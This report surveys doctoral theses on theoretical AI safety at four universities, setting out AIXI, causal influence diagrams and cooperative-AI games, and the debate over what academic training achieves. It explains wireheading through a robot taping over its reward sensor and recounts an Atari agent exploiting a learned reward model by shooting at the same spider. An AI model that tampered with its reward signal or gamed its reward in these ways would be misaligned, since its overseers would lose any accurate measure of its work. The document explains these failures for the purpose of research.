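# PhD theses on AI safety and the theory of idealised agents at ANU, Oxford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon

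## The theses, the four universities and the ideas they share

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including unintended harm. Some of the work is purely theoretical. A researcher defines an *idealised agent*, a mathematical model of a decision-maker, often with unlimited computing power, and then proves what any such agent would do. For example, the researcher might ask whether it would let people switch it off, or whether it would tamper with the signal that scores its performance. From about 2012, a small number of students who worried about advanced AI wrote doctorates on such questions, mostly in computer science departments.

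Much of this work came from four universities, and at each it centred on one or two senior people. At the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, this was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, an uncomputable model of an agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans to maximise its reward. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. At the University of California, Berkeley, Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which also lists the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan on its *Our People* page. At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the central figure is Vincent Conitzer, who moved there from Duke University around 2022 and leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL).

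### The basic ideas

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and acts on it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the version that most of these theorists use. This version comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the *reward*. The *history* is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's actions are moving and sucking, its observation is the reading on a dirt sensor, and its reward is one point for every step at which the sensor reads "clean".

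A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history. "Suck if the sensor reads dirty, otherwise move one square left" is a policy, but a poor one, because the robot soon ends up against a wall. To compare policies, theorists add up the rewards from each one, usually giving later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If γ is 0.9, a point received two steps from now is worth 0.81 of a point now.

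Rewards are uncertain, so the agent needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is *expected utility*, which multiplies each outcome's utility (a number for how good it is) by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose the robot can take a short cut past the stairs. Nine times in ten it finishes early and earns 10 points, and one time in ten it falls and loses 50. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. An agent that maximises expected utility would instead take a slow route that always earns 6 points.

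Most RL research also assumes that the next observation depends only on the last observation and action, so the agent can forget everything earlier. Leike drops this assumption and says that practical algorithms are not the focus. "Idealised" here means that the theorist studies what would be true of such an agent if somebody built it, without trying to build it.

*Wireheading* is when an agent takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. Suppose the robot's floor keeps getting dirty, so even a diligent robot sees a clean reading on only 80% of steps and averages 0.8 points per step. A robot that tapes over the sensor so that it always reads "clean" averages 1. Taping the sensor is the better policy under the reward the designer wrote, and a more capable robot is more likely to find it. The theorists therefore treat wireheading as a consequence of maximising reward rather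 than a malfunction, and they look for changes to the set-up that would remove the incentive.

One tool for finding such changes is the *causal influence diagram*, a graph of chance, decision and utility nodes whose arrows show causes and what the decision-maker can observe. In the robot's diagram, arrows run from its action to the state of the floor, from the floor to the sensor reading, and from the reading to the points. Another arrow runs directly from the action to the reading, because the robot can reach the sensor. The action can therefore affect the points by two routes, and the route that skips the floor represents the robot taping over the sensor. Sealing the sensor in a box removes the direct arrow. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, makes this reasoning exact and shows that one can often rule out an incentive from the shape of the graph, without knowing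 any probabilities.

With two or more agents, the best choice for each may depend on what the others do. The standard notion of a stable outcome is then the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. For example, two delivery robots from rival firms meet at a narrow door. If both give way, they take turns and each earns 3 points. If one barges through while the other gives way, the first earns 5 and the second 0. If both barge, they jam the door for a while and each earns 1. Whatever the other robot does, barging earns it more (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so the only equilibrium is for both to barge, although both firms would prefer that both robots give way.

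Work at two of the universities extends these ideas. At Oxford, Fox's *Causality and strategic reasoning* (2024) uses causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. At Carnegie Mellon, Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* starts from the observation that AI agents differ in some ways from the players game theorists usually study. For instance, one robot might read another's program before they interact.

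### How a doctorate works

A doctoral student spends several years on research under a *supervisor* (called an "advisor" at American universities) and writes it up as a thesis. Catt (2022) did the research for *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* from July 2018 to April 2022, a little under four years. American doctorates tend to take longer. Conitzer was at Carnegie Mellon for his from 2001 to 2006.

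The supervisor matters a lot, perhaps especially in a theoretical subject, where only one person in the department may know the material. A student who wanted to write on AIXI in 2012 had few alternatives to ANU, where Hutter worked. Leike thanks Hutter for reading closely and insisting on rigour, and adds that the thesis would not have existed without Hutter's theory of universal AI.

Examiners decide whether a thesis is good enough. At Oxford, two examiners, at least one from outside the university, read the thesis and question the student in an oral examination. ANU sends the thesis to outside examiners, who report in writing. American universities use a committee, which usually includes the supervisor. Conitzer's committee had five members, and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, chaired it. Carnegie Mellon candidates must defend the dissertation and meet all other degree requirements before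 they can take part in graduation ceremonies, according to the university's *Doctoral Candidates* page. In all these systems, examiners judge whether the work is correct and new. Students don't have to show that it makes AI safer, so a pass is good evidence that the mathematics is sound but almost no evidence that it is useful.

Other researchers have usually reviewed most of the work in a thesis before the examiners see it. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where anonymous referees reject most submissions. According to Conitzer's CV, AAAI, a large general AI conference, accepted 15% of submissions in 2022, and the 2021 multi-agent systems conference where he and Caspar Oesterheld published their paper on delegated game playing accepted 25%. Students often build their theses from such papers. Carey's thesis contains three, and Catt's is based on three published papers, two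 under submission, one in preparation, and a textbook.

This habit makes it harder to tell who proved what, because nearly all the papers have several authors. Crediting each thesis with everything in it would count some results twice. Two chapters of Catt's thesis are papers whose first author is Michael Cohen, later a student at Oxford, and the thesis carefully identifies one section of each as Catt's major contribution. In the paper on an agent that explores safely with the help of a mentor, that section covers the experiments.

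Some funding goes directly to students, as scholarships or fellowships that cover fees and living costs. Leike lived on ANU scholarships. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on risks from advanced AI, paid for research workshops that Leike ran and helped with travel, but did not pay for the degree. Carey thanks Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a large AI safety programme, for generous funding. Fox studied at a doctoral training centre funded by the British government's engineering research council, so no safety funder had to approve the subject.

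Money may also go to the *group*, meaning the supervisor's lab, which spends it on students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors. Catt acknowledges a project grant from the Australian Research Council. FOCAL began with grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and another private funder. On its *Announcements* page, the foundation told prospective students to apply to Carnegie Mellon's computer science department in the ordinary way, so the department, not the funder, chose the lab's students. The foundation now funds individual students too. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists Emanuel Tewolde, a student of Conitzer's at FOCAL. A fellowship ends with the student's degree and leaves the department no money to hire the next student, while a group grant can pay for several students in turn until it ends.

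### Which theses count

This report includes a thesis if it earned a doctorate at one of the four universities, its subject is in decision theory, wireheading, incentives or cooperation, and there is evidence, in the thesis or in the author's own words elsewhere, that the author worked on it out of concern about harm from advanced AI. The thesis can come from any department, so Carey's is included even though the degree was in statistics.

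| Author | Title | Year | Department | Supervisors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* | 2016 | Computer science, ANU | Marcus Hutter | What AIXI and similar agents can learn and compute |
| Tom Everitt | *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* | 2018 or 2019 | Computer science, ANU | Marcus Hutter | Reward tampering and incentives |
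| Catt | *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* | 2022 | School of Computing, ANU | Marcus Hutter, Joel Veness | Universal agents, including safe exploration |
| Carey | *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* | 2024 | Statistics, Oxford | Robin Evans | Incentives and safe shutdown |
| Fox | *Causality and strategic reasoning* | 2024 | Computer Science, Oxford | Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate | Causal games |
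| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* | 2021 | Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, Berkeley | Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell | Machines that are uncertain about people's goals |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Unconfirmed | By 2026 | Computer Science, Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer | Cooperation between programs and between delegates |

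That makes seven theses, though details of two are uncertain. Everitt's thesis is dated 2018, but the ProQuest database gives 2019, which may only mean that the university conferred the degree the year after Everitt submitted. Oesterheld's graduation date is less clear. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, an undated profile from a training programme for safety researchers, lists him as a graduate of Carnegie Mellon, yet in AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast episode released in February, the host Daniel Filan still introduced him as a PhD student. The degree is probably recent, though the episode may have been recorded months before its release. The title of his thesis is unconfirmed, so the best guide to his work as a student is his refereed papers, of which ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar* page lists twelve.

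AI safety clearly motivates four of the seven theses. Carey opens his abstract with the worry that advanced AI could escape its programmers' control. Everitt and Hadfield-Menell put safety and alignment in their titles. In the abstract of their research agenda, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn of "disastrous consequences" when AI systems interact. The Future of Life Institute's short biography, *Caspar Oesterheld*, also describes the safety of future AI agents with conflicting objectives as central to his work.

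The theses by Leike, Catt and Fox are borderline cases. Leike's abstract does not mention danger from AI, and the introduction describes the field's ultimate goal as a machine at least as capable as a human. There is decent circumstantial evidence that AI risk was a motive: Leike had support from MIRI and travel money from FHI, and fellow students pressed Leike to read more of *Less Wrong*, a web forum where people argued about AI risk. But none of this is a stated motive. Leike later led alignment research, but that does not establish the motive for the 2016 thesis.

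Catt lists "AGI safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) as a keyword and has a chapter showing that a very thorough explorer eventually destroys or disables itself. But Catt sets out to defend the claim that universal AI is a realistic way to *build* general intelligence, and a reader could fairly call that the opposite of a safety project. Fox names designing safe AI systems as one application of causal games and analysing economic policy as another. A strict reader would count only four of the seven theses as safety work, and Everitt's would be the only one from ANU. The table includes all seven because the borderline three share supervisors, co-authors and methods with the rest, but any claim about what safety-motivated students achieved should hold without those three.

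Five more people seem to belong: Cohen, Lewis Hammond and Joar Skalse at Oxford, and Rohin Shah and Scott Emmons at Berkeley. The evidence on Hammond's motive is good. The University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond* page describes research on safety and cooperation between agents, with the aim that people develop and govern AI "safely and democratically", and lists an affiliation with FHI. Emmons has written with Russell, Conitzer and Oesterheld on assistance games, in which a machine serves a person's goals without knowing them exactly. But the titles and dates of their theses are unconfirmed, so the count excludes them. If all five qualified, the total would be twelve, and Oxford, with five, would overtake ANU.

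Even a complete table would omit students who began a doctorate out of concern about AI and left without the degree, whether for a job or because the subject went nowhere. A count of finished theses will therefore make the route look more reliable than it was. Leike thanks eleven fellow students by name, and only one of them, Everitt, appears above. Some of the other ten were surely on other degrees or working on other subjects, but Leike does not say which, so the drop-out rate is unknown.

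The table also misses authors who kept their motive to themselves. Leike recalls that for decades serious researchers avoided talking about human-level AI, and that "crackpots" filled the gap and damaged the subject's reputation. This had only just changed by 2016. A student who wanted to pass an examination and then get a job could well have written up a theorem about rewards or games without mentioning the reason for it. The rule therefore probably undercounts the early years, when students had the most reason to keep quiet, and some of the apparent growth in safety-motivated theses after 2016 may come from authors being more open about their motives.

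The seven theses are connected, so a mistake in one underlying idea could undermine several of them. Carey traces the causal work to conversations with Everitt at FHI in 2019, and thanks Fox and Hammond as collaborators. Hutter supervised all three ANU students.

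## Four views of what the theses achieved

People disagree about whether the theses made AI safer, which examiners don't assess. Some think the theses turned vague worries into mathematics that computer scientists can build on. Others think the mathematics drifted away from those worries because universities reward the wrong things. A third view is that the theses mainly produced a handful of trained researchers, regardless of what happened to their theorems. The most sceptical view is that departments worked on these subjects only while donors paid for them. Many people who hold these views are talking about academic safety research in general, but Leike and Hadfield-Menell have discussed their own doctoral work.

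### Turning worries into theorems

A worry like "AI systems might interact badly" is hard to research because nobody can prove or refute it. Conitzer and Oesterheld show what a formal version adds. They consider the objection that if developers gave every AI system the right goals, the systems would have no conflicts and game theory would be irrelevant. They respond with a game in which two AI agents together provide a service. Each agent picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower of the two levels determines the quality of the service. People care only about that quality. Each agent cares about it too, but gets a bonus of 4 for picking the lower level, or 2 if they tie.

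If both agents pick 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, so it drops. If both pick 6, each gets 8, and an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. The same reasoning works at every level, and in the only equilibrium both agents pick 0 and get 2 each, while people get a worthless service.

It seems a stretch to call these agents "almost perfectly aligned" when the bonus is 4 on a scale of 7, but the result doesn't depend on the short scale. With levels from 0 to 700 and the same bonus, undercutting a tie still loses one unit of quality and gains two units of bonus, so the agents still end up at 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding levels brings the agents' goals as close to ours as we like.

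Economists have studied this game as the "Traveler's Dilemma" since 1994, which is much of the appeal. When a safety worry can be stated as a known game, theorists can use existing results about it, and sceptics can challenge a specific assumption, such as that the agents meet only once.

Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, including Carey and Fox, are more ambitious. In a joint post introducing their research, they say they hope to build "a formal theory of safe A(G)I based on causal foundations". They argue that many of the words people use about AI safety are causal. For example, an agent is a system whose goals cause its behaviour, and manipulation depends partly on how one party influenced another's actions. If so, a graph of causes and effects could help to define these words precisely, and regulators might use the definitions to decide what counts as enough evidence of safety. The group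 can already point to papers that derive safety-relevant properties from a causal model, and to one in which the analysis suggested a better design, but they still only hope that the work will help regulators.

Hadfield-Menell claims less for the theory. In a 2021 interview with Filan, recorded near the end of the Berkeley doctorate, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool for studying how much a person can convey to a machine about what they want, and how cautious the machine should be as a result. Hadfield-Menell did not think that designing current systems as solutions to an assistance game would meaningfully reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). Systems powerful enough to be a threat would have to keep track of their uncertainty about people's goals, and current methods weren't good enough at that. But the theory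 did show that better methods for estimating such uncertainty were worth a lot of investment. This is probably the most defensible version of the view, because the theorems can help researchers decide what to work on even if nobody builds the idealised agent.

### What universities reward

Leike wrote one of these theses and then moved away from this kind of work. The Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), a podcast interview from when Leike led a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives the fullest account of this. Leike became interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its safety around 2012, while working on ways to verify software during a master's degree. This interest is better evidence of a safety motive than anything in the thesis, although Leike described the doctorate's purpose more broadly, as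 understanding AGI theoretically.

In 2012, nobody knew how people would build AGI. Leike therefore wanted a general subject that would stay relevant whatever happened, and AIXI looked like a good start because one could prove things about it. Then two DeepMind systems succeeded with deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks). DQN learned to play Atari games from screen images, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Leike concluded that safety researchers should work on deep reinforcement learning.

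Deep RL had very little theory for someone with Leike's training to use. Theorists could guarantee how quickly a program learns when it keeps a separate entry for every situation. Real problems have too many situations, so the program has to generalise, and even the simplest way of generalising can fail completely in a two-state example. Neural networks often work, but they are even harder to analyse. Many clever people had already tried to develop the missing theory, and Leike decided to experiment on existing agents instead.

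Leike still saw value in the thesis. If RL is the right way to describe the problem of general intelligence, AIXI proves that the problem has a solution, and Leike found the model helpful for imagining what an advanced agent would be like. Leike regretted "getting lost in some of the technical details", which matter for publishing a paper but are less informative about real systems.

At DeepMind, Leike worked on *reward modelling*, in which people judge an agent's behaviour, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. The method relies on behaviour being easier to judge than to produce, as with a backflip, which most people can recognise but few can do. Researchers could also watch the method fail. In an Atari game that awards points for shooting spiders, the agent learned to stand next to a spider, start shooting and then turn away.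 The learned reward counted the shot as a likely hit, so the agent kept collecting reward for missing the same spider. More human feedback during training fixed this.

Some work, such as designing a computer chip, is too complicated for anyone to judge directly. Leike proposed training helper agents that each report on one aspect of the work, like heat or speed, and having people judge the helpers. This *recursive* version was still an idea in 2019. Leike hoped it would deal with reward tampering, side effects and interference with off-switches all at once. Everitt and Hadfield-Menell had written about some of the same problems, so the disagreement was mostly about method.

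Leike also thought that safety researchers should be part of the project that builds AGI, because theory from outside would not be enough. Leike's job at such a project was an obvious reason to think so, and Leike admitted that preferring experiments might be a personal bias. DeepMind still did theoretical work, with one of the three groups in its technical AGI safety team studying agents' incentives.

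Leike thought academic theory was too far from the systems people were building. MIRI, the Berkeley non-profit, had almost the opposite complaint. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI, objected that academic AI had no room for theory whose only product is clearer thinking, which he called "deconfusion". He gave the example of a child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity and asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as muddled, but a student today can learn better concepts from Georg Cantor's work. Soares thought researchers were similarly muddled about what it means to "aim" a powerful AI at a task.

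Results of this sort usually sound obvious once stated, so they make unimpressive papers. Soares knew of no AI venue that welcomed them, and apologised for having written academic papers that explained badly which confusion they cleared up. Part of the motivation for the first paper on assistance games was to understand the limits on how well people can communicate their goals, but Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this motivation could not have got through peer review in 2015. The published paper therefore left out some of the reasoning about safety.

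A more serious charge is that the need for results pushes people towards the wrong problems. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets some toy results, and stays in the field, although Wentworth thinks he has made no progress on any problem that is likely to matter. A doctorate might well make this worse, since a student needs several finished results within a few years and can't easily submit a thesis that explains why they couldn't solve the problem. However, Alice and Bob are on short grants and training programmes, so if Wentworth is right, leaving the university doesn't remove the pressure for results.

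Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, gives a reason to expect this. In most fields, researchers pick problems that look just within reach, but people chose alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend) because it matters, and nobody has made sure it can be solved. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), MIRI's co-founder, argues in *AGI Ruin* that the whole safety field is failing to make meaningful progress. Christiano partly agrees but thinks researchers can still learn a lot from experiments and failures before the stakes become critical.

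Defenders of academia reply that the alternatives have had worse problems, and that a thesis at least leaves a public record that the next student can check. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that some insights might help people build more powerful AI, and reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't expect to share their ideas. He admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* later said that, in some areas, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried or why it had failed.

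Publishing also pushes researchers to be clear. *The role of academia in AI safety* concedes that academia is slow and bureaucratic, but argues that it forces people to make concrete advances and is how the rest of the world tells knowledge from quackery. Leike regretted the technical details, but still wanted safety researchers to write more papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, because vague blog posts are hard to criticise or build on. Oesterheld, then a doctoral student, argued in a forum comment that students benefit from the custom of supervisors putting their names on papers they contributed little to, because it gives supervisors a reason to care whether their students publish.

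Soares's favourite historical example also seems to support the other side. Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of notes, until James Clerk Maxwell put the ideas into a few equations. Soares took this to mean that researchers needn't promote half-formed ideas. But the ideas spread once Maxwell had formalised them, and a good theoretical thesis also formalises ideas. That leaves open whether these students formalised the right ones.

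It is fairly clear that publishing changes how people present safety research, since Soares and Hadfield-Menell both describe this from experience. The evidence that it leads them to work on the wrong problems is weaker, consisting mainly of Leike's regret and an invented story about Alice and Bob.

### Training people

Perhaps the people who learned to prove the theorems matter more than the theorems. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) makes the general case for PhD training, mostly in the voice of Adam Gleave, who had worked with Hadfield-Menell. Gleave thinks the field is short of *research leads*, people who come up with ideas, pick the good ones and decide what to do when results arrive. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell in one meeting whether it is promising. A student who brings a new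 idea every week therefore gets far more practice than someone who works alone and learns only twice a year whether an idea was good.

Gleave agrees with much of the criticism of universities. In Gleave's view, doctoral students learn to predict whether a project will work but learn very little about whether it matters for safety, and "academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact." Gleave argues only that most other ways of training research leads are worse.

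Some evidence supports this. Gleave observes that most research leads at industry laboratories seem to have doctorates, and Leike said that a PhD in machine learning was probably the best qualification for a research scientist's job at DeepMind. But people who can get into a good doctoral programme might have done well anyway. *What's the causal effect of a PhD* raises this doubt and suggests that the benefit depends entirely on how good the supervisor's judgement is and how much time they have. Gleave agrees that admissions may explain a lot of the success. Nobody seems to have done a fair test, which would compare students with equally able people who turned down a place.

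Gleave's more specific example is that safety researchers without a doctorate or a close mentor often leave out basic precautions, such as comparing a new method with a simple one or repeating an experiment to see how much the results vary. This is useful, but it is about experiments, and most of the students covered here proved theorems. It is less obvious which of their habits carried over to an industry laboratory.

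*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an anonymous post by someone who left a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, describes a much worse kind of training. Projects last for months or years before students learn whether they worked, and the supervisor may not know the subject. Academics tend to ask whether an idea is publishable before asking whether it would help, while companies can tell researchers which problems are urgent. The author still thinks a doctorate is a good place to develop judgement, because students have time to try their own ideas and watch them fail. The author adds that a safety-minded student may take a place from someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would otherwise have hired another safety researcher. Theory also needs little computing power, which makes these theses a better fit for a university than most current safety research.

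The biggest drawback of a doctorate is the time it takes. Under Gleave's post, one commenter argued that anyone who expects transformative AI within ten years should start research immediately, because it could arrive next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every scenario, and that half as many years of work could be worth more if a doctorate tripled its quality. If the degree takes five years and research done during it counts for nothing, then after *T* years someone who skipped it has done *T* units of research and someone who took it has done 3(*T* − 5). The two are equal at seven and a half years. By year ten the graduate is ahead by 15 to 10, but if AI arrives in year five, the graduate has contributed nothing. The tripling is only a guess, and counting research during the degree as worthless is unfair to someone like Carey, whose thesis was about safety.

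*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends applying partly because students can leave later if a better opportunity comes up. If training is what matters, a student who learned a lot in two years and then left to join a safety team counts as a success.

The view about these particular theses also includes the claim that industry hired most of the people who wrote them. Leike went into industry, but Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

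### Depending on donors

According to *AI safety researcher career review*, talented safety researchers can find plenty of funding, including for doctorates, and the field mainly lacks people able to use it. This is good news for students, but it doesn't show what a department will do when a donor stops paying.

One view is that departments made room for these subjects only while donors paid. Nobody prominent seems to have argued this at length, and the argument for it comes from more general complaints about academia. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes academics who compete for grants, choose topics that a committee will like, and crowd into fashionable areas. Some professors hire a student for a particular project because they have won a grant for it. If this is how departments work, a donor can pay for a few theses on a subject without changing how the department spends its own money.

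Theoretical work may be especially vulnerable to funding problems. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that if good work stays hard to evaluate for years, funders can't easily tell whom to support or justify the spending to others. A grant could then run out before anyone knew whether the research was good.

"Only" is probably too strong. Hutter devised AIXI years before any of these students arrived, and Leike and Fox had scholarships or public money. The claim is more plausible for a laboratory that began with donors' money, such as FOCAL. It is also not evidence about quality, since a department can stop working on a subject because the useful work is finished.

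### Where the views disagree

Most of these views can be true together. A student could prove a sound theorem that doesn't address the original worry, learn to do research along the way, and take a job in industry, and the department might never admit another student to work on the subject. Gleave holds both that universities have poor incentives and that they train people well. The views conflict on three questions.

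**Does the finished thesis still address safety?** If it does, its main results should bear on a choice that worried developers face, and they should still roughly hold for an agent with limited computing power. If people working on real systems have used the results, that is further evidence. The critics would be right if the danger appears only in the introduction, or if the theorems depend on something no real system could have. Citations are weak evidence either way, because theorists cite one another whether or not their work makes anyone safer. An author's later opinion of the thesis is stronger evidence, especially when it is unflattering, as Leike's partly was.

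The authors' later work is evidence of what the theses achieved, but whether they kept using the theory is a separate question from whether they kept working on safety. If they kept using causal graphs or game theory when they could have done something else, that would support the view that the theses laid useful foundations. If they dropped the theory but kept working on safety, that would favour the view that the training mattered most. It would count against the theory only if they dropped it because it hadn't helped, rather than because experiments paid better or were easier to publish. The training view would be weaker if most of them left safety altogether, or if colleagues without doctorates did the same work equally well. With seven theses, one or two careers could change the conclusion.

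A new student who started after the donor's money ended, on an ordinary scholarship or a public grant, would be good evidence that a department had continued the subject with other money. Hiring a new professor in the subject would be stronger evidence. A department with no new students after the grant would fit the sceptical view, unless the supervisor had also moved or retired, in which case the money might not be the reason. A student who starts in the last year of a grant may finish four or five years later, so theses can keep appearing long after a department has stopped taking new students.

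## Australian National University: universal agents and reward tampering

All three ANU theses build on Hutter's AIXI, although Leike's shows that it can behave terribly and looks for something better.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. An environment, written ν, gives the probability of each possible percept (an observation together with a reward) after any history and action. AIXI initially gives each ν the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, so each extra bit halves the weight.

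*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the rest in two steps. AIXI first mixes the environments' predictions. If it takes the actions a₁ to aₜ, the probability it gives to the percepts e₁ to eₜ is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

where the sum runs over all the environments. Then, after a history h, it takes the action a with the largest Q*(h, a). This is the total reward that AIXI expects, according to the mixture ξ, if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

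AIXI learns by using Bayes' rule to update the weight it gives each environment. When a percept arrives, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to that percept, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. An environment that gave the percept probability zero therefore gets weight zero.

Suppose there are only three environments, each with two buttons that pay a fixed reward.

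| Environment | Program length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |

If AIXI can press only once, left is worth ½ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0 = 0.45 and right is worth ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.4, so it presses left.

With two presses, the information from the first one matters too. If AIXI presses left first, it gets 0.6 with probability ¾. The weights then become ⅔ for A and ⅓ for B, so its best second press is left again, for a total of 1.2. Otherwise it gets nothing, which reveals C, and it switches to right for 0.6. The average is ¾ × 1.2 + ¼ × 0.6 = 1.05. If it presses right first, the reward always reveals the environment, and AIXI goes on to earn a total of 0.6 in A, 2 in B or 1.2 in C. The average is 1.1, so AIXI presses right first.

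The real AIXI weighs infinitely many environments, and Leike worked out exactly how uncomputable it is. No algorithm can converge on AIXI's exact choices, even if it runs forever, but one can converge on choices within any fixed margin of the best.

### How a bad prior ruins AIXI

The length of a program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", but Leike challenged this by constructing languages that make AIXI behave absurdly.

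A *dogmatic prior* is a set of starting weights over environments that makes AIXI follow a chosen policy, provided the policy's expected reward is not too low. The policy can be any computable one, such as "do nothing". Each environment is given a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent does nothing, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. Suppose the twins have 99% of the weight and the originals 1%, and rewards are scaled so that an agent can average at most 1. The expected average reward for doing something is then at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, so AIXI does nothing if it expects an average reward of even 0.02 from doing nothing.

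AIXI also never learns that the threat is empty. As long as it does nothing, each environment and its twin make the same predictions, so no percept can shift weight from one to the other. The language behind this prior needn't be outlandish either, since with these numbers any program from the ordinary language runs in it with only seven extra bits.

In Leike's example, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic AIXI could stick forever to a policy that gets one bit in three right, although tossing a coin would get half right. Another of Leike's languages makes AIXI indifferent to what it does if it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Every program in that language begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, so every action looks equally good when averaged over all the possible strings.

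One could defend AIXI with a weaker standard. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike proved that every policy does, as long as the environments include all the computable ones.

No new policy can beat an old one in this sense. To do so it would have to differ from the old policy somewhere, so after some history the old policy would be more likely to take a certain action, say pressing left. Consider an environment that plays out that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent presses left and 0 for ever if it doesn't. The old policy does better there. A program for this environment has to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is always on the list.

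The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, named after Shane Legg and Hutter, has a similar problem. It is a weighted average of an agent's rewards over all computable environments. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own weights, but with other weights AIXI can score almost 0 while another agent scores almost 1. Leike concluded that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

The safety lesson is that better planning doesn't fix a bad prior, because the agent may plan to avoid every experience that would correct that prior. In theory, designers could use a dogmatic prior to keep AIXI to a policy they trust, as long as that policy yields reasonably high reward. But the agent would then do only what the designers could already have programmed.

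### Exploration and traps

AIXI's trouble is partly that it explores too little. Laurent Orseau had already proved that a Bayesian agent can stop exploring because it no longer seems worthwhile, and then miss a better option that opens up later. Leike's alternative is *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, with chances equal to the current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. With the three button environments, there would be a one-half chance that it first acts as if it were in A.

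Leike proved that this agent is *asymptotically optimal* on average. If the real environment is on the list, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best possible future reward shrinks to zero.

To see why, divide the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Those in the first have a best policy that also works well in the real environment. Those in the second predict more reward than the real environment gives, and the shortfall lowers their weight. The rest predict too little reward. The agent may not notice this while it follows their policies, but it does when it draws an environment from the first group and receives more reward than they predicted. It keeps drawing from the first group because the real environment never loses all its weight.

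That argument is enough if the environments are deterministic. In stochastic environments, a shortfall might just be bad luck, so the full proof is statistical. The agent's predictions about its own experience converge to the truth, and its weights stabilise. Any environment that keeps a lasting share of the weight must then give the relevant policies nearly the same expected reward as the real environment does.

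The guarantee of asymptotic optimality has no deadline, so the agent may behave arbitrarily badly for any finite time. It also compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so a robot at the bottom of a pit, where no action helps, counts as optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try the pits, because one of them might contain treasure. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

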